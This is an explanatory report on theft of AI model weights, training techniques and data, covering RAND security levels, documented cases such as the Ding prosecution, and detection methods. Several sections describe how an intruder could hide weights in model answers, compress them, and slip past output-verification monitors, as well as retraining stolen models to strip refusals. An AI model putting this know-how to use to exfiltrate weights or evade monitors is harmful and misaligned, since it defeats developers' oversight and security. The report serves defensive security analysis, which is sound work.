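Kao and Tadepalli found that the revenue of companies that lost secrets fell by about 40 per cent within five years, relative to other companies in the same industry. Companies where the attempted theft failed had no such fall, which suggests that losing the secrets caused it. The comparison isn't perfect, since a company with poor security might also be badly run in other ways, but the two groups looked similar beforehand.

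There is much less evidence that the thieves gained. Only 27 cases involved a suspect company with publicly traded shares, so Kao and Tadepalli could rarely follow the companies that received the secrets and looked at exports instead. American exports in the affected sectors fell by about 40 per cent over ten years (the December draft had 60 per cent, so the estimate is not very stable). Chinese exports in those sectors fell at first and later recovered, with no clear gain. However, if a Chinese factory used stolen technology to replace imports, the benefit would appear in domestic sales rather than exports. The catalogue is good evidence that theft hurts its victims, but it cannot show that China's technology advanced sooner.

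The revenue losses were largest in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli favor the explanation that stolen technology in faster-moving industries would soon have become obsolete anyway, though they accept that there are other explanations. AI is one of the fastest-moving industries, so if they are right, a stolen AI technique should lose its value quickly.

The catalogue does not yet provide much direct evidence about AI. Thefts were publicly announced a median of 2.2 years after they began, so a list that ends in 2024 would miss many recent thefts even if victims eventually discovered them all.

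### Whether AI is easier to absorb

Stolen AI would arguably be unusually easy to use, because a model's weights are the finished product, whereas someone who steals the plans for a jet engine still has to build it. Early in March 2023, someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta had shared only with approved researchers. Within about a week, a programmer had the smallest one running on a laptop. This was easier because Meta had already published the design and the code. A thief who took only the weights of a secret model might first have to work out how to run it, which would probably take a competent laboratory weeks or months.

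China also has many competent laboratories. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from 2025, cited expert estimates that Chinese AI was only seven to ten months behind American AI. If the East German pattern carries over, a rival this close should be able to make good use of what it steals. But being close also limits the gain, because a rival that would have built an equally good model in eight months can't gain more than about eight months by stealing one, unless the stolen model also speeds up its later work.

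A stolen model might write code, produce training data or run experiments for the thief's engineers. The older technologies have no close parallel, since a stolen bomb design can't carry out research. The Cipher Brief treats unreleased models as the greatest concern because developers may build some of them to automate AI research. Such a model could partly make up for a shortage of skilled people.

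Running a model is much easier than making the next one. A thief can learn very little from the weights about how the developer chose the data, which experiments failed, or what the engineers did when a training run started to go wrong. People who have trained large models know much of this without having written it down. Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore seems to apply fairly well to training models but poorly to using them. A rival that steals only the weights advances once, and may fall behind again when the victim releases its next model.

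The value of stolen information also depends on what the rival can get without stealing. East Germany faced a Western trade embargo and had few legal ways to obtain advanced technology. BSE's summary lists this as one reason the results might not apply elsewhere, along with the planned economy and changes in how spies work. It suggests, however, that the results may still be relevant to centralised states such as China and Russia. A Chinese AI developer can read the open literature, download capable models for free and hire people with experience abroad, so it has less to gain from theft than East Germany did.

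### Computing power as a limit

A thief still needs chips, but how many depends on what the thief wants to do. Training takes far more than running a single copy. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight and each fragment of text. For a model with a trillion weights, all of them in use, and 15 trillion fragments, that gives:

6 × 1 trillion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

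A chip that sustains 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 2.6 million days to train the model, so the developer would have to run about 26,000 of them for 100 days. A thief who steals the finished weights avoids that work. The weights take up two terabytes, which would just fit in the memory of about fifteen Nvidia H200 chips, at 141 gigabytes each. The thief would want more chips for working space, but any large company or government could get a few dozen.

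A few copies of a stolen model might be enough for a team of hackers looking for flaws in software, but not to offer the model to a whole economy or to run thousands of automated researchers. According to an article in Foreign Affairs, American companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and the Chinese share is around 10 per cent. If both sides had the same model and devoted the same share of their chips to it, China could run about a seventh as many copies. It would also have fewer chips for experiments, so it would probably take longer to turn the stolen model into a better one.

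Chinese developers have complained about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the bans on shipping advanced chips to China were his company's problem, and that money never had been.

According to an article in The Cipher Brief, a thief could get round much of this by distillation, using a stolen model to train smaller ones that need fewer chips. DeepSeek has shown that this works with its own models, passing R1's reasoning ability on to smaller ones. But distillation only eases the chip shortage, because the large model has to run for a long time to produce the training examples and the smaller one usually loses some of its ability.

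The limit also changes with policy and enforcement. In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries' data centres, although a government might hesitate to put stolen weights on a foreign company's machines because someone there could recognise them.

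Chips could thus limit a rival's AI progress, as uranium limited the Soviet bomb program. If a rival is short of chips, stealing this year's best model may help it less than stealing a technique that halves the computing power needed to train the next one.

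## Stealing model weights

A thief who copies a finished model saves the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand fragments of text. At that price, the money reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion fragments of output.

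The thief also escapes the developer's control, because the usage limits, filters and logs of a hosted service don't come with the files. The weights do include the model's training to refuse certain requests, but a thief can train the model further until it stops refusing. The thief can also train it on new material, such as an army's own documents, or test attacks on the stolen copy before using them against people who still rely on the original, as with the copied spam filter.

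The thief still lacks most of the know-how for making the next model, although the weights reveal some of it. Their arrangement shows how many layers the model has and how large each one is, and RAND thought a thief might be able to infer the whole design from this. A model can also sometimes reproduce passages from its training data.

### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

Most people who work on protecting weights now use the vocabulary of the 2024 study. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from government, security companies and AI developers, and listed 38 ways an attacker could get at a model's weights. They sorted these "attack vectors" into nine categories:

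- running unauthorised code
- misusing existing logins
- breaking the access-control system itself
- going round the main defences, for instance to a less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI
- reaching guarded data or networks, for instance by eavesdropping
- physical entry
- tampering with suppliers
- recruiting, bribing or blackmailing people

The methods range from exploiting unpatched software to a military takeover of the building. The AI-specific category includes distillation, which doesn't require access to the weights.

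RAND also divided attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC) and defined a security level (SL) to match each one:

| Attackers | Who they are | Some of what the matching level adds |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | SL1: access logs, a second proof of identity at login |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | SL2: weights kept only on servers, reviews by outsiders |
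| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: approval by several people, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| OC4 | Leading state hacking groups on standard operations, of which they can run over 100 a year | SL4: limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| OC5 | The most capable states on their few top-priority operations | SL5: a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

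The experts scored the feasibility of each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. The score represented roughly how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 defences. An attack counted as a success if it directly helped the intruder towards the weights, even if it didn't reach them on its own. Many experts gave ranges or comments instead of scores, and most commented on only a minority of the methods, so the researchers estimated a "center of mass" of opinion instead of calculating an average. They assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which the matching attackers scored above 1 on the method the defence was meant to stop.

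Eight of the methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that plans only for criminals and its own employees could reasonably ignore all eight, but that would leave it open to a foreign intelligence service. An excellent firewall also won't stop a bribed engineer, so strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another.

The experts agreed fairly well about the weaker attackers but much less about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper half of the scale is therefore best treated as informed opinion.

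### Where developers stand

Developers' commitments have mostly aimed below the level needed to stop a determined state. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced protections at roughly RAND's SL3 against criminal groups, corporate spies and similar attackers, but said that state programmes specifically targeting the company were out of scope. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended RAND's levels for models with certain dangerous abilities, though it adopted each level's goals and not its list of measures. Outsiders can't tell from either company's document how well its defences work.

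Gekker, Steratore and colleagues wrote in *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) that companies and governments had yet to adopt systematic practices for AI security. They asked more than 20 experts what mattered most. A national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage came first. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights while a model is running, came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. Several of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security, so they have an interest in finding a need for more of it.

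The most ambitious plans come from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose members include security staff from leading developers. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft standard, assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Developers would keep the weights in an enclave, a part of the network with no connection to the outside world. A physical limit on the enclave's outgoing bandwidth would prevent theft even if the other defences failed, and data too large to send within that limit would have to travel on encrypted drives.

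This would be expensive and inconvenient. Each enclave has to fit in one building, so developers might no longer be able to train a model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues also point out that today's chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory. Chipmakers need years to change such features, so the draft concentrates on measures that developers must plan well in advance.

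In 2024, RAND said that SL5 was not currently possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) argues that builders could now construct SL5 facilities with proven technology. But these facilities would only run finished models, on fixed software and with very limited connections. These limits might suit an intelligence agency or an emergency service. A public chatbot would be much harder to run that way, as would a laboratory whose researchers change their code every day.

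### Size as a defence

Nobody can pass on a terabyte of numbers in a conversation, as they could an algorithmic insight. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from a think tank that consulted 21 security experts, calls weights uniquely defensible for this reason. If the defender limits how fast data can leave the building, the theft becomes a long transfer:

time = size of the file ÷ permitted rate

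Copying one terabyte of model weights out at one megabyte a second takes about 11.6 days. A file half that size would take 5.8 days, and a two-terabyte file about 23. Throughout the transfer, the defender's staff have a chance to notice it and cut it off. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing bandwidth.

A limit on outgoing data works best where little data needs to leave, as in a cluster of chips used only for training. A public service is much harder to restrict. If 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes, the service sends out three terabytes daily, which is as much data as a large model contains.

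This may explain part of a heated disagreement among the experts RAND interviewed. Some thought limits on outgoing data would be an incredibly useful defence and would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* adds that monitoring tools from ordinary office networks may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data centre. Limits on network traffic also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

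### How far compression helps a thief

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Companies already compress models to half or a quarter of their size to run them more cheaply, but those models have to work in compressed form. A thief can compress the weights further, because the stolen copy doesn't have to work until the thief has repaired it.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimated how much difference this makes. They imagined an intruder who already controls a server and hides the weights in the model's answers to accounts that the intruder also controls. The time needed is then:

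days = compressed size ÷ (daily output per account × number of accounts × share of the output that can carry hidden data)

They assumed a model with 1.8 trillion weights, which takes up 3.6 terabytes, and at most 200,000 accounts and a tenth of the output. At those maximum values, their formula gives these times:

| What each account receives in a day | Full model | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
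| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

Brown and colleagues say that compression cuts the time from months to days, which fits the middle row. If a service outputs only text, stealing even compressed weights takes about half a year. The kind of output matters as much as compression, so a developer could gain a lot by separating the servers that hold the weights from those that send out images and sound.

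It is also doubtful that a thief could compress a large model 32-fold without ruining it. The best evidence is for a small model with 1.5 billion weights. Researchers reduced it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and retrained it on a billion fragments of text, after which it scored 54.9 per cent on a common test of general knowledge, down from 56.5. They call this 16-fold compression, though those figures imply about 14-fold. A model with 7 billion weights did much worse, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at about 1.5 bits per weight, but they had retrained it on only a twentieth as much text. They also suggest that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160-fold, but for that model they measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not whether it could still answer questions. Fourfold compression is routine, but nobody has shown that a leading model can be compressed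 much further and keep most of its ability.

The time saved matters because a longer theft gives the defender more chances to notice. If the daily chance of detection is p and the theft takes T days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. Brown and colleagues set p at 0.1 per cent, which is a guess. Against a defender that poor at detection, the theft in the middle row would succeed 89 per cent of the time even without compression. If p were 5 per cent, the uncompressed theft would succeed about once in 400 attempts and the compressed one about four times in five. Compression therefore helps a thief most against a defender who is fairly good at noticing intruders but needs a few weeks to do it.

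The researchers tested two ways to make the theft harder. The first was to train the model so that its weights compress less well, which raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10 per cent. The second keeps rearranging the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. An intruder could easily undo this for a single layer, but restoring a whole model seemed much harder.

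### Checking answers for hidden data

A developer can also check whether answers leaving the server contain hidden data. A language model often has several natural ways to continue a sentence, and an intruder who controls the server could encode data in the choice between them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting this by rerunning the model to check its answers.

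A model normally picks each fragment of text using random numbers, which the software generates from a starting value called a seed. If the developer records the seed, a separate trusted machine can repeat the calculation and should pick the same fragments. A fragment that differs may be part of a hidden message. The machine needs to check only a random sample of answers, and checking an answer takes less computation than writing it.

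Untampered answers don't always match either, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how the work is divided among them. An intruder can hide data among these harmless mismatches, so the check slows the leak without stopping it. Rinberg and colleagues estimated that, on a model with 30 billion weights, an intruder who wanted to stay hidden could use less than 0.5 per cent of the output's capacity. That would stretch a one-day theft to more than 200 days, by which time the model may have lost much of its value. They report the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another, which matters for a service that produces billions of fragments a day.

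A follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), tested the 2025 rule on runs of 250 answers from four models, sounding the alarm at the first fragment that the rule classed as dangerous. This caused false alarms in 98 to 100 per cent of the harmless runs. The test applied the rule harshly, since the earlier paper had left each developer to decide how to combine evidence from many fragments.

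Their own method adds up weak evidence across answers. It should have at most a 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, if future traffic resembles the honest traffic used to set it up. When the intruder didn't know the seed, the method caught them in every test run, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, with no false alarms. On two of the four models, however, it caught the intruder in fewer than 2 per cent of runs when they knew the seed and deviated only where honest mismatches are common.

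The second intruder has to work very slowly, however. On one of those two models, the fastest leak the researchers tried carried about 0.03 bits per fragment. At that rate, a terabyte would need more than 250 trillion fragments, about as much text as the service with 100 million users sends out in a year. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into fewer than 9,000 fragments, or a few long answers. Such checks therefore protect the weights much better than they protect small secrets, including any password that might give an intruder a faster way to the weights.

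### Recognising a stolen model

After a theft, the owner may want to show that a suspicious model is a copy. Brown and colleagues tested a forensic watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that records when and where a particular copy was stored. Adding a 128-bit message to one layer took a tenth of a second. In the tests, further training corrupted fewer than 3 per cent of the bits, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message.

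The further training used only 1.2 million fragments. The researchers had used about 800 times as many to repair their compressed model, so a thief who compressed the weights might damage the mark more. The researchers also didn't test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose. The owner needs the suspect's weights to read the mark, and a state using the model in secret won't hand them over.

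Fingerprinting requires no preparation. The owner compares its model with the suspect's and looks for similarities that separately trained models wouldn't have. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena described a test in 2025 that needs only the models' answers. When it flagged one model as derived from another, it was right 90 to 95 per cent of the time, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the real derivatives. They tried it on more than 600 models, none with more than about 4 billion weights. An error rate of 5 to 10 per cent is low enough to justify an investigation, but not to accuse a government of theft. Similar answers could also come from distillation, in which case the suspect never had the weights.

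### The public record

According to the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, there was no confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025. Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed one since.

RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. One was Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and the other was a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a watermarked copy of an older model. The Mistral leak, at least, began with someone who had legitimate access.

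In other incidents, attackers use a model without authorisation but don't take its weights. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used keys stolen from Microsoft customers to reach OpenAI models on Microsoft's servers and bypass the models' safeguards. The group got the models' answers but couldn't copy or retrain the weights, and Microsoft could shut it out by cancelling the keys.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying weights leaves the original untouched, so the owner may have no reason to investigate. RAND reports that most intrusions by sophisticated, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they know of never become public. A company that discovers a theft may also keep quiet for the sake of its investors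 or at the request of investigators.

The lack of public reports of a theft is more reassuring if a theft would be likely to become public. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a state has stolen a leading model at 20 per cent. Hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 5 per cent if the public would hear about such a theft 80 per cent of the time, but only to about 18 per cent if the public would hear about it 10 per cent of the time.

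The lack of public reports of theft is stronger evidence that criminals have not stolen weights than that states have not, because criminals would probably try to sell the weights, publish them or demand a ransom. Both of the leaks that RAND cites became known because the models appeared online. A state that wanted a model for its own hackers or researchers would have strong reason to keep it off the internet.

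## Stealing algorithmic insights and training data

Stolen weights give a rival one model, but a stolen training technique can improve the models it trains later. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to write the kind they prefer. A rival that had learned of this method before researchers described it publicly could have made every language model it trained afterwards more useful.

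Insights can also partly make up for a shortage of chips. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance fell by half about every eight months. Over a year that comes to a factor of:

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

A developer using year-old techniques would need almost three times as much computing power to get the same result as one using current techniques. Much of the improvement in techniques came from published work, so a thief could gain only the part that developers kept secret.

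### Why an insight is harder to guard than a file

One of the insights on RAND's list of examples concerns how to divide computing power between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. In 2022 Google's laboratory DeepMind compared two of its language models. Gopher had 280 billion weights and had learned from 300 billion fragments of text. Chinchilla had only 70 billion weights but had learned from 1.4 trillion fragments. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per fragment, they took roughly the same computing power to train:

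Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ operations

Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

Chinchilla did better on most tests than a model four times its size and was much cheaper to run. Developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they used. The remedy was to train on about 20 tokens of text for every weight. DeepMind published this result, so nobody had to steal it. If DeepMind had kept it secret, a limit on outgoing data would not have protected it, because the rule is short enough for an employee to pass on in conversation.

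Other insights are much bulkier. To steal a complete training system, a thief might have to copy tens of thousands of lines of code. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. An insight is also harder to defend when more people need it for their work, since each of them can leak it. Some insights are partly visible from outside. For example, every competitor could see from OpenAI's first reasoning model that the approach worked.

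Knowledge of failed experiments can also be valuable. A rival who learns that a promising method doesn't work at large scale can avoid months of testing it on many chips. A researcher may mention such a failure without thinking of it as a secret.

### How RAND studied the ways insights leak

RAND's researchers consulted 20 experts, half at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half in writing. They also held eight longer interviews. The experts judged which attack methods were feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, and which defences would help. The researchers turned these judgements into scores on a five-point scale and adjusted the security level where the attackers' and defenders' scores were far apart.

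The paper doesn't include the scores for each method, so readers can't see how closely the experts agreed. The panel had only one specialist in AI research and one in AI safety. The rest came from various branches of security, so the panel was probably better at judging how spies work than how much a restriction would slow a laboratory down.

The list has 44 methods of attack, in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Only six are new, and five of those involve watching, listening or talking:

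- drawing secrets out of an employee in a seemingly innocent conversation
- obtaining them from a former employee
- watching or listening from outside the building
- planting a camera or microphone inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder

In the sixth, an attacker poisons a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets. Reading over someone's shoulder can also be effective. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers who tried to get sensitive information just by looking succeeded 91 per cent of the time. About half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

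The experts rated human spying and other non-technical methods that exploit careless staff or poor procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Some technical methods were just as widely available. Amateurs can use exposed passwords, exploit a badly configured system, or tamper with free software that a developer relies on. A company therefore needs both its personnel department and its network engineers to guard against insight theft.

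Intruders could also steal secrets through a developer's own AI tools. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may suggest a secret technique to an engineer who has no permission to see it. An intruder with that engineer's login could then ask the assistant for more.

### Compartments and the five insight security levels

RAND mainly recommends dividing secrets into compartments, so that one careless or disloyal person can't give away everything. It defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). Each level corresponds to the attacker class of the same number and is added on top of suitable protection for weights. A developer can choose different levels for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

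RAND illustrates the levels with an imaginary company that has found a cheaper way to train models. A researcher on the data team needs to know how well this recipe works with different kinds of data. The table shows how she would find out at each level:

| Level | Some of what it adds | How the researcher gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that watches for attacks on laptops and servers | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
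| ISL2 | Sharing only with those who need to know, exit procedures for leavers | Her manager asks the other team, which sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Compartments with codewords, no personal devices, monitoring of staff behaviour | She gets a summary without the secret details, through a channel that records the transfer |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, travel rules, review of publications | Two people must approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark |
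| ISL5 | Separate secure buildings, government-style vetting, no remote work | Staff carry the summary between buildings, and she doesn't know who wrote it |

At ISL1, an intruder who takes over her account gets the recipe. At ISL2 and above, the intruder gets only the summary, so the developer gains a lot from a change that costs little. The higher levels protect against people with much more skill or better access, such as a foreign state's spy on the staff.

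Compartments that limit what each researcher can see also slow research. A researcher has to know what to ask about other teams' work, and whoever summarizes it for her has to guess which details matter to hers. If the summary leaves out an important detail, her team may spend weeks collecting the wrong data. The American atomic bomb project faced the same problem. General Leslie Groves wanted strict compartments, but Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director at Los Alamos, persuaded him to accept a regular meeting where scientists could discuss one another's work. This probably helped them build the bomb sooner, but it also let Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, learn about work well outside his own.

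At ISL4, employees would have to report relationships that might expose them to pressure, and take compulsory holidays so that a colleague could spot anything odd in their work. At ISL5, they might have to live on site. Only people with one country's security clearance could see certain insights, which would be especially hard for American AI companies. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had first degrees from China. A company that shut out its foreign staff might lose more time than a thief could gain by stealing its insights, and some of those staff might go home and take what they knew with them.

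The experts agreed on the basic measures at ISL1 and ISL2, the need for compartments, and the danger from insiders. They disagreed about physical defences such as soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals. Most of those with a background in intelligence thought these were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. The most controversial measures were those that would harm productivity and company culture. Hardly anyone denied that these would work or that they would do this harm, so the disagreement was about whether protecting the secrets justified it. RAND leaves that decision to each developer.

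Developers also need to decide early whether to set up secure buildings and vetting programmes, because these can take years to put in place and some insights lose their value within weeks. Such measures could make sense for a company that expects to keep producing secret techniques, but they make little sense for protecting only one.

### What stolen training data would save

RAND counts methods for cleaning and choosing data as insights, but not raw datasets. Data deserves separate treatment because some kinds would save a rival much more than others.

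Collected text is bulky and often easy to replace. Fifteen trillion fragments of text, at about four bytes each, take up 60 terabytes, 30 times as much as a model with a trillion weights. Anyone can download a large part of the web from the non-profit archive Common Crawl, so stealing web text would mostly save a rival the work of cleaning it. Stealing a private collection, such as medical records or a publisher's archive, could help more because the rival might have no other way to get it. The rules for deciding which text to keep are far smaller than the text, and may be more useful to an engineer who already has plenty of it.

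Human-written training examples are expensive to produce but take up little storage. For the first stage of training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts with good answers. At three kilobytes each, they would take up 39 megabytes, less than many phone apps. Developers now also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write much harder examples. A thief could train on these immediately, saving the fees and the months spent finding experts and checking their work. The time saved would be smaller for a rival that could hire its own experts or get similar answers from a public model.

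A training environment is software in which a model practises a task, such as repairing a program, and receives an automatic score. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The hard part is designing tasks that teach something useful and scoring rules that the model can't cheat. A rival who stole a good set of environments would avoid much of that work and could use them for several generations of models, but would still need the chips to train models in them.

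Evaluation sets, the questions and tasks that a developer uses to measure its models, are usually too small to teach a model much. But they reveal which abilities the developer cares about and would help a rival tell which of its own experiments had worked. If the rival trained on them, its scores would rise whether or not its model had improved. The theft could also harm the owner, who could no longer be sure that a high score on those questions reflected a model's ability.

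### The documented cases

The most fully documented public case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. From May 2022, he spent about a year copying confidential files to his personal cloud account. Reported amounts differ because prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, a later indictment alleged more than 1,000, and the evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The files described Google's AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Under RAND's definition, the chip designs would not be algorithmic insights, but some of the software probably would.

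*Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan*, a February 2025 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, lists seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft against Ding, up from four counts of theft in March 2024. A jury convicted him on all 14 in January 2026. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he found too little evidence that Ding, while copying the files, had known or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The seven theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, fined him $25,000 and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution.

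Courthouse News reported an earlier ruling in which Chhabria said that the espionage charge didn't require proof that China had ordered the theft. Prosecutors therefore failed to meet a lower standard than proving that a state was behind it. They did show that Ding had applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme, but not until late 2023, months after the copying. The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing against his conviction.

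There is also little sign that the theft sped up Chinese AI. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and circulated a document about Google's computing platform that said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models. No public evidence shows that anyone used it to train a leading model, or that a stronger Chinese developer received the files. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

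The State Department nevertheless imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms in October 2026. AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the department's finding that Zhisuan had "engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets. Because of the "or", the department didn't have to show that Zhisuan had benefited. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor also under sanctions, denied having invested in Zhisuan.

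An intruder at OpenAI came closer to the kind of theft that RAND describes. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging in early 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, so better protection for the weights wouldn't have prevented the theft. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement. Nobody has publicly shown that a rival received or used the details.

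The best-known breach involving training data was at Mercor, a supplier that recruits experts to write and grade training material for AI developers. In spring 2026, Mercor confirmed a security incident connected to attackers' tampering with LiteLLM, a free program for linking software to AI models. A criminal group using the name Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor. Wired reported in April that Meta had paused its work with the company and that OpenAI was investigating whether its training data had been exposed. The material that developers give such a supplier can reveal which skills they are trying to teach their models and how they judge the results, so one breach could expose several competitors' plans. The public evidence points to criminals rather than a state, and nobody has shown that another developer trained on the data. But a state might still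 obtain it later, because criminals can sell what they steal.

In September 2026, Google published a threat report on other hackers seeking AI models and source code. Looking for this material does not by itself save a rival any time.

### How a developer might find out

Ding's case shows that a company can hold records of an employee's uploads for months before anyone examines them. According to the 2024 indictment, he avoided immediate detection by copying text into new documents before uploading it. Google noticed a later upload in December 2023, and Ding told an investigator that he had only wanted a record of his work. At the end of that month, the company learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It searched his network history only after that, and found the uploads that had begun 19 months earlier.

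Software that flags unusual file access might catch such copying sooner, but it produces many false alarms because researchers often change projects. If a company has 2,000 employees and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of them each month, investigators must look into 20 innocent people a month, and there may be no thief to find. Programmes for spotting disloyal staff also look at signs such as unusual travel and building visits. These can help investigators decide whom to check first, but innocent people travel and work late too. A programme that treated a researcher's nationality as suspicious would be unfair and would miss anyone who sold secrets for money.

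Decoys can also help trace a leak. RAND suggests "canary traps", in which each person or team gets a slightly different version of a secret document. If one version turns up elsewhere, the developer knows whose copy leaked. The differences must be harmless, or they could ruin the work of honest colleagues. None of these methods detects a researcher who remembers a technique and describes it to a friend.

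Sometimes the first sign of a possible theft is a rival's product that uses an unpublished method. By then the rival may have had the method for a year, and may have found it without stealing it. Another technique on RAND's list, speculative decoding, speeds up language models by having a small model guess the next few fragments of text and a large one check them all together. A Google team published it in November 2022, and a DeepMind team that had independently developed nearly the same idea published its version less than three months later. Both teams belonged to one parent company, but rivals who read the same papers and face the same costs can also arrive at the same answer. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek each published a method for training reasoning models in the same week.

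Some invented numbers show how weak this sign can be. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has stolen a certain method. If it has, there is a 60 per cent chance that its next product will use the method. If it hasn't, there is still a 30 per cent chance that its engineers will find the method themselves. When the product does use it, the chance of theft is:

(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 0.095

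The chance of theft has risen from 5 to just under 10 per cent. If the product also contained an arbitrary detail from a canary trap, one that independent engineers would choose only once in 1,000 cases, the chance would be about 97 per cent, assuming a thief was still 60 per cent likely to copy it. But a competent thief would test the recipe before relying on it, and might well replace that detail with something better.

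## Copying a model's abilities by questioning it

A rival without access to a developer's files can still learn from the developer's finished model through distillation, which means training another model on the finished model's answers. Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model being trained the student.

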